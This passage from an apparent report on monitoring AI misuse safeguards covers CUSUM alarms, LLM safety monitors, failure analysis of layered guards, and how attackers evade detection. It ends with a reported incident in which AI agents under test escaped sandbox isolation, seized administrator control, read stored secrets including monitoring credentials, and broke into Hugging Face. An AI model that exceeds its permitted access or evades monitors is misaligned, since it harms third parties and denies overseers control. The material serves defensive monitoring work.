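The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most *δ*₁ + *δ*₂. A developer with a fixed threshold can skip the first step and raise the alarm when the lower bound passes 1%.

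The test reacts only to changes that make the model worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried it on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the several distortions they applied to the images, only shifting them in a random direction consistently set off the alarm, although this looked like the mildest distortion to a human eye. An alarm that reacted to any change in the images would also have gone off for harmless ones. Attackers targeting the biology classifier may change their topics or languages every month, but the developer needs an alarm only if more of them succeed.

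However, the version of the test that allows for gradual drift tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. If the classifier misses 0.5% of attempts for 100 days and then 2%, the average takes another 50 days to pass 1%, even with unlimited labels. After 300 days at 0.5%, it takes 150. The gambler's bankroll is similarly slow to recover. After 100 days at 0.5%, it has shrunk to about two billionths of a dollar, and the gambler needs almost 6,000 more cases to reach $20.

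### The CUSUM rule

A standard remedy, noted by Podkopaev and Ramdas, is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any test rejects. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that if each test has at most a chance *δ* of ever raising a false alarm, the combined tests run for at least 1/*δ* cases on average before raising one.

Running thousands of tests side by side sounds laborious, but the CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum") does it with a single number. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. The developer chooses a normal miss rate *p*₀ and a bad one *p*₁ that it wants to detect, here 0.5% and 2%. It then proceeds as follows:

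1. Start the score at zero.
2. For each labelled case, add the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at the bad rate than at the normal one. A miss adds ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) = ln 4, or 1.386. A stopped attempt adds ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)), which is −0.0152.
3. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a height *h*.

About 91 stopped attempts lower the score by as much as one miss raises it. At the normal miss rate, misses come about 200 attempts apart, so the score usually returns to zero before the next one. At a 2% miss rate, they come about 50 attempts apart, so the score climbs. Because the score resets at zero, good performance before a reset can't offset later misses.

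Lorden's result means that the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^*h* cases. Setting *h* to ln(100,000), about 11.5, makes that mean at least 100,000 cases, or about nine years at 30 cases a day.

After the jump to 2%, each case adds on average

0.02 × 1.386 − 0.98 × 0.0152 ≈ 0.0128

This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish the two rates. Dividing the height by this divergence gives the approximate detection delay, 11.5/0.0128, or about 900 labelled harmful attempts. At 30 a day, that takes 30 days.

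At a 2% miss rate, the month's allowance of 100 misses runs out after 15 days. For the alarm to go off by then, the developer needs at least 60 labelled cases a day, and more to leave time for a repair.

The delay depends heavily on the size of the jump and the supply of labels. The table gives the approximate delay for a rule set up to detect each new rate, with *h* at 11.5:

| Miss rate after the jump | Average gain per case | Labelled cases needed | Delay at 30 a day | Delay at 300 a day |
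|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 0.0027 | 4,300 | 143 days | 14 days |
| 1.5% | 0.0065 | 1,800 | 59 days | 6 days |
| 2% | 0.0128 | 900 | 30 days | 3 days |
| 5% | 0.0712 | 160 | 5 days | 13 hours |

The developer doesn't know the new rate in advance, and a rule designed for 2% is less sensitive to smaller jumps. The rule's score tends to fall when the true rate is below about 1.08%, so a breach at 1.05% could continue for a very long time before the alarm went off by chance. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes rules that consider a range of possible new rates at once, but they require more computation. The developer could also run two or three CUSUM scores side by side, each designed for a different jump.

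A total failure is much easier to detect. If somebody switches the classifier off, the alarm is triggered after nine misses in a row, which takes about seven hours at 30 cases a day. The month's allowance would run out in about the same time. A four-hour outage would produce only five labelled misses and raise the score to 6.9, too low to trigger the alarm. With 300 cases a day, which planted test requests can easily supply, the alarm would go off within 45 minutes.

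### Trading false alarms against delay

Making false alarms rarer adds little to the detection delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Raising the guaranteed mean time between false alarms from 100,000 to a million cases adds 2.3 to *h*, which adds about 180 cases to the delay. A developer therefore has little reason to accept a false alarm every month.

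It is also hard to improve much on CUSUM. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, Lorden showed that as the required time between false alarms grows, no other rule can achieve a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay. But this result assumes that the developer knows both miss rates, and it applies in the limit of very long times between false alarms, which a real monitor may be far from.

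The guarantee of 100,000 cases is very cautious for the biology classifier. Misses are so rare that, with *h* at 11.5, the true mean time to a false alarm is closer to 20 million cases. *E-detectors* (2022), which builds CUSUM-like rules out of e-processes, notes that a developer who knows enough about normal behaviour can set a much lower alarm level than the general guarantee requires. For this classifier, lowering *h* to about 6.3 would bring the true mean down to roughly 100,000 cases and cut the delay in detecting a jump to 2% to about 450 cases, or 15 days.

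The lower setting risks extra false alarms if the developer has underestimated the normal miss rate. The 0.5% estimate is based on ten misses in 2,000 tests, a result also compatible with a true rate of 0.8%. That rate is still within the threshold, but with *h* at 6.3 it would set off a false alarm about once every 8,000 cases, or every nine months. With *h* at 11.5, the average gap between false alarms would be close to 90,000 cases.

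A more cautious developer might want false alarms to be rare at any miss rate up to 1%, since none of these rates is a breach. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves that, under this requirement, the shortest possible delay when false alarms are very rare depends on how far the new rate is from the nearest acceptable one. It also constructs a detector that achieves this delay without knowing either rate. For the biology classifier, the acceptable rate nearest to 2% is 1%, so the average gain per case falls from 0.0128 to 0.0039. With *h* still at 11.5, detection takes about 2,900 cases, or 98 days.

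The 30-day figure applies to an alarm that detects a departure from 0.5%. An alarm that proves a breach of the 1% threshold takes about three times as long. A developer short of labels would probably do better to use the faster alarm and treat each alert as a reason to investigate.

### Alarms for single answers and conversations

Sequential tests can also monitor one conversation as it unfolds. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares them with a much simpler monitor. In the paper's set-up, a second model, the verifier, scores how safe an answer or conversation looks after each step. The simple monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a fixed cut-off.

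They chose the cut-off by risk control, which uses labelled examples to keep an error rate under a stated limit. One version keeps the false alarm rate under the limit on average over possible sets of examples. A stricter version does so for all but a small share of those sets. They compared both with two versions of e-valuator, a sequential test that estimates at each step how many times more likely the scores so far are to come from bad outputs than from good ones. The first version of e-valuator raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/*α*, as an e-process does, and the second uses extra examples to adjust the alarm level.

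The first task was to spot wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The false alarm rates stayed within their limits except for the e-process version of e-valuator, which exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's answers. That version's guarantee assumes that the ratio is exact, but the monitor has to estimate it from data, which may explain the failure.

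The sequential tests caught more wrong solutions than the simple cut-offs in some settings, but caught them later. The simple cut-offs typically raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution.

Schirmer and colleagues next tested the monitors on two sets of harmful content. The first, FineHarm, consists of single exchanges. The verifier for this set was trained on similar data, and the simple monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers. The second set consists of conversations in which Anthropic's testers tried to get harmful replies from a model. The verifier for this set was Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. The monitors caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks, and one of the sequential tests did best. The simple cut-offs again raised their alarms earlier on both sets.

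The quality of the verifier mattered more than the statistical method. When the team replaced the mathematics verifier with the model's own confidence in each word, which takes almost no computation, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around 50%, at a false alarm rate of about 30%.

Risk control can also limit missed detections, which e-valuator can't do. To keep the average miss rate under 1%, the developer needs at least 99 harmful examples, and the monitor must catch all of them, which leads to more false alarms.

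These monitors score one output at a time, so they can't show whether the safeguard as a whole is getting worse. They also assume that the labelled examples come from the same population as the traffic after release. If attackers find a wording that Llama Guard scores as safe, the promised miss rate no longer holds, and the method gives no warning. To detect the change, the developer would still have to label a sample of outcomes and track them with something like a CUSUM score.

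Xie's 2026 discussion paper on sequential inference explains why that assumption is hard to defend for deployed language models. Users adapt to earlier replies, and the model, its tools and the documents it draws on all change. The paper proposes summarising each interaction as a score and watching for a lasting change in that score, but it contains no experiments. After an alarm, the developer may have to discard its old error guarantees and calculate new ones for the changed system.

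### Linked cases, late labels and unreliable graders

The CUSUM calculation assumes that the labelled cases are independent, but somebody whose request gets through will probably send more like it. If each such person gets two more requests through, three people can set off an alarm that was meant to require about nine unrelated misses. False alarms then become more frequent than the developer expects.

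The developer can limit this by sampling at most one request per person, but then it no longer measures the miss rate per request. It can instead use a version of CUSUM that Xie, Zou and colleagues describe, in which the probability of each result depends on the results before it. This works in theory if the developer can model how cases depend on each other, which is difficult when attackers keep changing their behaviour.

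Late labels don't affect the false alarm guarantee, and Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for labels that arrive in delayed batches. But the time spent waiting for labels adds to the detection delay. If reviewers need two weeks to label each case, the 30-day delay becomes 44 days. Reviewers can dismiss a plainly blocked request in seconds but may need an expert to spend days assessing a disguised success, so if the developer enters results as they come in, the score will at first be based mainly on easy cases and the misses will appear late. Entering cases in the order the requests arrived avoids this, but then no result can be entered until all earlier cases have been labeled.

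An unreliable grader also slows the alarm. If it recognises only 60% of misses and never records a false one, a rise in the miss rate from 0.5% to 2% looks like a rise from 0.3% to 1.2%. Detection then takes about 1,500 cases instead of 900, even if the developer knows about the undercount and adjusts the alarm rule.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a cheap, imperfect grader with a small number of true labels. The grader labels a large batch of cases, and people label a few more. The method measures the difference between the grader's average and the people's average on the cases that people label, then uses it to correct the grader's average on the large batch. The false alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the grader is.

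They tested this on a small language model answering questions, with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. From step 200 they gave the model harder questions, and its average error rate since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using true labels alone. This cut the delay after the breach by about 12%, from 250 steps to 220. A better machine grader shortened the delay further. These results come from a lenient setting that allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm.

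The method can correct an error only if it appears among the cases that people label. Suppose a new jailbreak fools both the classifier and the grader, and accounts for one in 1,000 labelled cases. At 30 true labels a day, people will see one about every 33 days, and the method cannot correct for the jailbreak until they do. If a developer relies on the grader alone, the alarm can fail completely. For example, if the true miss rate doubles while the share of misses that the grader recognises halves, the recorded rate stays the same.

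### Attackers who stay out of sight

Confidence sequences, e-processes and the choice of *h* all limit false alarms, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy these guarantees. Guaranteeing prompt detection requires separately assuming that the miss rate rises by at least a certain amount and that the labelled cases are a fair sample of harmful attempts, and attackers have reasons to make both assumptions false.

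Attackers may not need many successes. Suppose one person has a universal jailbreak and needs five answers for a dangerous project. Five misses among a month's 10,000 harmful requests would raise the miss rate by only 0.05 percentage points. If the developer labels a random 30 of the roughly 333 harmful requests each day, the sample has a 38% chance of including at least one of the five. One sampled miss would add 1.386 to the score, and that increase would fade within about three days. The safeguard would still meet its 1% threshold, so there would be no breach to detect. The developer therefore needs other defences against one careful person, in addition to a miss-rate alarm that protects against a general decline.

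Labelled cases are unlikely to be a fair sample in any case, because a developer usually finds harmful attempts when something about them looks suspicious. Suppose half of all attackers start disguising their requests as ordinary coursework, and the disguise always works. None of these requests reaches the reviewers, so the miss rate among labelled cases stays at 0.5% while the true rate rises above 50%. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same way would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. Only a random audit of all traffic, an outside report or a different kind of monitor could reveal the change.

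The miss rate can also look acceptable because of requests from people who pose no threat. If the classifier stops 9,800 of 10,000 requests in a month and skilled attackers get the other 200 through, the miss rate is 2%. If novices send another 10,000 crude requests and the classifier stops them all, the rate falls to 1% and the classifier appears to meet its threshold. But 200 answers still get out, twice the number that the risk model allows. A developer whose risk model limits the number of harmful answers should therefore run a second alarm on the estimated number of misses per day.

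## Failure mode analysis of safeguards and of their monitoring

An alarm on the miss rate works only if requests reach the log, a grader labels them correctly and somebody reads the alert. If one of these steps fails, the developer may see no sign of a breach. Developers can use failure mode analysis to find such faults before they happen. It needs no attack data, so they can start before release. It can also reveal mistakes that no test of the classifier would, such as alerts that go to someone who has left the company.

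### Listing what can fail

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components and write down how each one could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have and how anyone would detect it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) classes this as forward chaining, because engineers reason from the faulty part towards the harm. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

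The table applies FMEA to the hypothetical biology classifier and its monitoring. The scores are illustrative. A detection score of 10 means the developer's current monitoring would almost certainly miss the failure.

| Component | Failure and cause | Effect | Test that would reveal it | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Does not run on a new product, because the launch checklist omits it | Every request on that product goes unchecked | Planted requests from an ordinary account on every product | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 |
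| Cut-off score | Too high after an update, because the new version gives lower scores | The miss rate rises on all products | The same labelled attacks before and after each update | 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 |
| Exemption list | Too broad, because a rule meant for one laboratory matches a whole reseller | Unvetted people use the model without the classifier | A planted request from one of the reseller's ordinary customers | 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 |
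| Classifier servers | Time out when busy, and requests pass through | Requests go unchecked at peak hours | A deliberate overload of a test copy | 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 |
| Request log | Loses records when storage is full | Audits and alarms use incomplete data | A comparison of logged requests with billing records | 4 × 6 × 9 = 216 |
| Grader | Drifts with the classifier it checks, because both learn from the same labels | The measured miss rate stays at 0.5% while the true rate rises | Expert labels on a sample that includes recent bounty finds, made without seeing the grader's verdicts | 8 × 4 × 9 = 288 |
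| Alarm | Nobody reads it, because its owner has changed jobs | A breach continues after the alarm goes off | An unannounced drill that somebody has to answer | 8 × 4 × 8 = 256 |
| Test accounts | Get extra checks that customers' accounts don't | Planted tests succeed while real attacks get through | The same requests from newly opened accounts | 6 × 3 × 9 = 162 |

Half of the rows concern monitoring. The grader and the alarm have the highest scores, although neither blocks requests. An analysis of the classifier alone would have left them out.

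Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran into a similar fault in the experiments for *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They set a detector's cut-off to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but the same cut-off blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in another collection. A cut-off can therefore become wrong when the traffic changes, even if nobody updates the detector.

Graders can change without notice too. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, used several language models to judge whether actions proposed by AI agents were dangerous. For one of the models, the service answered 50 of 112 batches with a different version from the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field in the record of each call. A developer that uses a grader through an outside service should log the version on every call and raise an alert when it changes.

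Some causes of failure are organisational. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which adapts FMEA to AI, lists unclear escalation paths and weak change control among the conditions that affect whether people detect and contain a technical failure.

### The trouble with multiplied scores

In the table, the over-broad exemption and the lost log both score 216, even though the exemption gives unvetted people an unprotected model and the lost log harms nobody until something else goes wrong. The ratings multiplied to get these scores are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not measurably twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings gives a number with no real meaning.

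Multiplication also exaggerates some small disagreements. If one engineer gives the wrong cut-off a detection score of 3 and another gives it 4, the second engineer's product is a third higher. Moving the grader's detection score from 8 to 9 raises its product by only an eighth. The car industry's joint FMEA handbook replaced the product in 2019 with a lookup table that gives most weight to severity.

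*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of tools for failure mode analysis, finds that language models speed up the writing and suggest new failures, but that the scores they assign are inconsistent and need human checking.

A developer with a risk model can instead rank failures by how many harmful requests they let through. Suppose a new product launches without the classifier once every two years, it receives 5% of the 10,000 harmful requests a month, and nobody notices the fault for 90 days. Each such launch lets through 1,500 harmful requests, an average of 750 a year. The risk model allows only 1,200 a year in total. Now suppose a wrong cut-off raises the miss rate from 0.5% to 5% for a week once a year. That lets through about 105 extra harmful requests a year. By this measure, the launch without the classifier is about seven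 times as serious as the wrong cut-off, whereas their products, 252 and 105, differ by a factor of 2.4. These estimates are uncertain too, but the developer can correct them as it learns how often faults occur and how long they last.

### How long a silent fault lasts

How long a fault goes unnoticed depends mostly on how often the developer runs the test that would reveal it. If faults occur at a rate *r* and the developer tests at intervals of *T*, a fault begins on average halfway between two tests, so it goes unnoticed for about *T*/2. If faults are rare compared with tests, the safeguard is down without anyone knowing for about *rT*/2 of the time.

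The next table assumes one fault a year that switches the biology classifier off completely:

| Time between tests | Share of time down unnoticed | Harmful requests let through per fault, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.006% | 7 |
| One day | 0.14% | 167 |
| One week | 1% | 1,167 |
| 30 days | 4% | 5,000 |

With weekly tests, these outages alone would raise the average miss rate from 0.5% to almost 1.5%, well above the 1% threshold. Daily tests would keep the average at about 0.64%, but an average fault would still let through 167 requests, more than the risk model's limit of 100 a month. To keep even the longest outage within that limit, the developer would have to test at least every seven hours, and more often to leave time for the repair.

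The formula assumes that the test reveals every fault. Suppose daily planted requests reveal 90% of faults and the other 10% are found only in a yearly review. The classifier is then down unnoticed about 5% of the time, almost all of it because of faults the daily test can't reveal. More frequent tests of the same kind would barely help. For example, no number of planted requests on customer products would have exposed the gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

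Alarms also need regular testing, because a broken alarm can go unnoticed until the next drill. An alarm that breaks once a year and is tested every three months is out of action about 12% of the time, so roughly one breach in eight would begin while the alarm was not working.

### Working backwards from an unnoticed breach

In FMEA, engineers analyze one failure at a time, so they learn little about combinations of failures. They use fault trees to analyze those. They start with the event they want to prevent, such as a breach that no monitor reports, and work back through its causes. They join causes with an "and" gate if the event requires all of them, or with an "or" gate if any one is enough.

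For the biology classifier, an unnoticed breach requires that a breach begins *and* every monitor misses it. A breach can begin because the classifier isn't running on a product, *or* the cut-off is wrong, *or* a new jailbreak is spreading. Engineers multiply probabilities at "and" gates if the causes are independent, and can add them at "or" gates if the probabilities are small.

Suppose the developer uses two monitors, one based on planted tests and the other a miss-rate alarm, and each is down 4% of the time. If their faults are independent, both are down at once 0.16% of the time. With two breaches a year, a breach would go unnoticed about once every 310 years.

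When the developer draws the tree, however, it finds that both monitors send their alerts through the same messaging channel, which is down 2% of the time. As a result, both monitors are silent about 2.2% of the time, and a breach goes unnoticed about once every 23 years. Giving one monitor its own channel, even an equally unreliable one, restores most of the protection and lengthens the interval to about 140 years.

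Engineers call the smallest sets of faults that can cause the event "minimal cut sets", and they look first for sets with only one fault. On the monitoring side of this tree, failure of the shared channel is one such set. A single setting that switches off both a safeguard and its log, as on Anthropic's feedback platforms, is worse, because it causes the breach and also keeps it from being logged.

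If staff test both monitors on the same day each month, the chance that both are broken is highest just before the next test. Testing them two weeks apart cuts their overlapping downtime by more than a third.

These calculations treat faults as accidents that strike at random. An attacker who learns that the alerts stop during maintenance can wait for maintenance.

### Safeguards that fail together

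Developers often also assume that the safeguards themselves fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), multiplying the failure probabilities of several safety techniques gives a combined risk of one in 10 billion, but this figure holds only if the techniques fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

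Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 0.1³, or 0.1%, of harmful requests get past all three. But if a tenth of each layer's misses are requests that all three miss, these shared misses alone make up 1% of harmful requests. Each layer also misses another 9% independently, which adds 0.09³, or about 0.07%. The total is about 1.07%, more than ten times the first figure, and narrowly fails a 1% threshold that three independent layers would easily meet.

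With *n* layers, a miss rate of *p* and a shared portion *β*, the share that gets through is approximately

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]^*n*

Reliability engineers call *β*, the fraction of each layer's misses that all layers share, the beta factor. Adding a fourth layer with the same shared weakness reduces the total miss rate only from 1.07% to 1.01%, because the shared misses remain. Keeping three layers but cutting *β* from a tenth to a hundredth reduces the total to 0.2%.

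Alotaibi and Ahmed give an exact formula for two layers that judge the same input. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Yang measured a correlation of about 0.43 between the misses of two language models used as judges. The models judged 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked, such as deleting a production database, and each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed 5.2%. Using a judge from another company brought no clear advantage.

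Fixed text-matching rules combined much better with a language model judge. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, and the rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. However, 1.3% is only seven cases, and Yang's formal tests did not establish independence.

An independent layer can also be of little use. The rules did not cover cloud systems, and they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of cases about such systems. An extra pack of rules then cut the rule layer's overall miss rate by a fifth, but the whole stack caught nothing new because the language models had already caught those cases. A developer that measured only the rule layer would have counted this as progress.

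Nobody tried to evade Yang's layers during the study. Alotaibi and Ahmed, however, put seven safeguards around two older open-weight models and used automated attacks to try to elicit 100 harmful behaviours. One safeguard, a separate guard model, provided most of the protection, so they also tested the other six without it. On the weaker model, those six together let through 57% of attempts. The researchers had predicted only 47%, even after allowing for shared failures by counting the behaviours that got past every layer when they attacked each one separately.

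The six layers together did better than the best single layer, which let through 65%. But none of the four tested pairs did better than its stronger layer. The guard model let through 3% under one kind of automated attack and 19% under another that made far fewer attempts. The models were small and are several generations old, so these percentages probably don't apply to current products. The results still show that a developer can't calculate a stack's miss rate from separate tests of its layers and has to attack the whole stack.

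It is less clear why safeguards fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that no pair of safeguards agreed detectably more than two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Some behaviours were easier to elicit than others, and this difference in difficulty explained 71% of the association between layers other than the guard model. Yang's estimates of difficulty's share range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. If difficulty is the main cause, buying safeguards from different suppliers will help less than a developer might hope.

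Shared origins may still matter, especially for the grader in the FMEA table. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when people use the same model to build, defend and test software, a flaw can pass through every stage because the model has the same blind spot in each. It cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge favours models similar to itself. A grader that was once independent enough may therefore need replacing even if it hasn't changed.

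### When no part has broken

Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven layers, run together, also refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts. When each layer ran by itself, only 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one layer. The remaining 23 percentage points came from interactions, since some layers alter the prompt or the model's instructions and others respond to the altered version. An FMEA would not have found this problem because no component had failed.

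Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is meant to find such interactions. Its users treat safety as a problem of control. As Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes it, the work has four stages:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, what they act on, and what feedback comes back.
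3. For each command, ask whether it could cause harm if it is missing, if somebody gives it when it is unsafe, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out the circumstances in which each unsafe command could occur.

In the biology example, one command is the safety team's instruction to reset the alarm's "normal" miss rate. Suppose the team does this every quarter, using the previous quarter's data, so that the alarm stays accurate. Taking the four questions in stage 3 in turn, an analyst might find these dangers:

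- The team installs a better classifier but forgets the reset, so the alarm reacts slowly to a decline.
- The team resets the alarm with data from a quarter in which attackers were already improving.
- The team resets it before the slow, difficult labels arrive, when the data consist mostly of easy cases.
- The team pauses the alarm during the reset and leaves it off.

The danger of resetting the alarm with data from a bad quarter is the hardest to see. Suppose the true miss rate rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, then to 0.95%, then to 1.3% over three quarters. A CUSUM alarm designed to detect a fourfold jump will tend not to go off at any of these rises, and each reset makes the higher rate the new baseline. After three quarters the miss rate exceeds the classifier's 1% threshold, even though the log is complete, the grader is accurate and the alarm works as designed. Developers can prevent this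 by requiring a review before any reset that loosens the alarm, or by adding a second alarm that always compares the miss rate with 1%.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) states that a loss can occur even when every part of a control loop works properly. It describes errors of timing and duration as especially hard to overcome, because people and AI systems act at such different speeds.

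Google's experience with ordinary software suggests that failure analysis should examine feedback most closely. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) describes a program that automatically reduced the computing resources reserved for services that weren't using them. In 2021 it received a wrong usage figure for an important service and, working as designed, scheduled a large cut. A delay of several weeks was meant to give people time to object, but the system sent no notice of the pending cut, and an outage followed. Falzone and Sloss find that engineers often understand the feedback in their systems less well than the commands. For an AI safeguard, the feedback consists of the log, the grader's output, the audits and the outside reports.

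### What published analyses have found

AI companies have been slow to adopt these methods, at least in public. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed ten techniques from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. It concluded that they would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI, but that companies should still take the simple step of learning from them. Three years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still described the use of established hazard analysis for frontier AI as comparatively limited.

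Mylius applied STPA to a published outline of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside a company. This brought out causes of failure that the outline had not made explicit, many of them human or organisational. In one scenario, staff detect a serious problem but delay the shutdown because the company wants the work finished and the security team lacks the authority to insist. Testing the model or its safeguards would not reveal this weakness. However, the outline was not meant to be complete, so the comparison doesn't show how much a thorough ordinary review would have missed. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

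Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a generic AI developer that uses coding agents internally. They applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and two related methods to laws, companies' published policies and other public material. They decided against failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees because both trace harm to the failure of individual parts, and fault trees also assume a clear triggering event.

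Carlucci and colleagues identified the hazard that safeguards no longer match what the deployed model can do, which a miss-rate alarm would not reveal. They also found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published descriptions. For example, the descriptions include a role with the authority to expand a deployment but none with the authority to pause or restrict one. Such roles may well exist inside the companies, so the gaps show what outsiders can't verify. A company would have to repeat the analysis with its own records to find out what is missing. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that other analysts would probably draw the system differently and find different hazards.

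The tools that help with the analysis can fail too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to software that uses language models to draft safety analyses. It identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls, results from different model versions in the same analysis, instructions that change between runs, and reports released with known errors. An automatic grader could have all of these problems. The team turned its findings into 29 rules and linked each to a check in the software.

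They also measured the rules' effect, which is rare in this literature. With 21 of the rules in place, the tool's average safety score on 20 test prompts rose from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no such difference. But the score measures how well the tool writes its analyses, so the increase doesn't show that the analyses prevent failures.

The best evidence of a practical benefit comes from Google. Mylius cites a pilot study in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Falzone and Sloss report that later analyses, each taking a few weeks of engineering work, found hundreds of scenarios. Both accounts are Google's own, and the pilot's estimate depends on hindsight. Neither account compares the results with what the same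 engineers would have found by ordinary review in the same time.

None of these studies measures whether failure analysis leads to fewer breaches of safeguards or helps developers notice breaches sooner. Mylius recommends that companies run a pilot with one or two people, track its cost and compare the hazards it finds with those they already know about. A stricter trial would plant 20 faults in a test copy of the safeguards, then have one team do an ordinary review and another do an FMEA or STPA in the same number of hours. If the team using FMEA or STPA found 15 faults and the other found 6, that would be good evidence for the method, but a result of 12 to 8 could easily be luck. The developer should take the faults from real incidents, because people who invent faults with a particular method in mind tend to choose ones it can find.

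## Incident reports: how safeguards failed and how long it took to notice

The biology classifier's alarm would take about 30 days to detect a jump in the miss rate to 2%, and about seven hours to detect that someone had switched the classifier off. Real incidents show how long developers have taken to notice failures. News reports often give only the date when the public learned of a failure, which can be months after it began and weeks after the developer knew.

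In most of the well-documented cases from 2026, the safeguard that failed was the network isolation of a model under test.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and went looking for the answers online. OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do, so it had switched off the classifiers that would block such behaviour in its products and was relying heavily on isolation.

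Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected it "earlier this week", which means between two and five days after it began. An automatic system that uses language models to sort security alerts had connected several signals. The company could tell that the attacker was an AI system, but not whose system it was.

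According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on internal systems. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so, and that OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

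OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents. Even nine days makes its monitoring look better than it was, because the agents triggered the 19 July alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, not by breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI says those systems played no part in the break-in. If the agents had not attacked them, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

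Isolation had also been failing for weeks before the attack:

- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** The monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff decided that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** A second alert followed an outage. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, and took it offline.
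- **7 July:** The tests resumed after repairs.
- **8 July:** Agents were back on the internet.

Counting from 26 May, an internal team noticed almost immediately, responders shut down the affected service after 40 days, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack after 55 days. A developer could truthfully report any of these intervals as its detection delay.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, early enough to have prevented it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and OpenAI acknowledges that some could have led to an earlier response. The FMEA table for the biology classifier lists an alarm that nobody reads as a failure, but in this case staff read the alarm, investigated it and misjudged what it meant. A drill that checked only whether somebody answered would not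 have detected this problem.

Staff responded faster on 19 July, but they still took about five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An attacker with access to the monitoring may be able to silence it, so a slow response can also make later detection less reliable.

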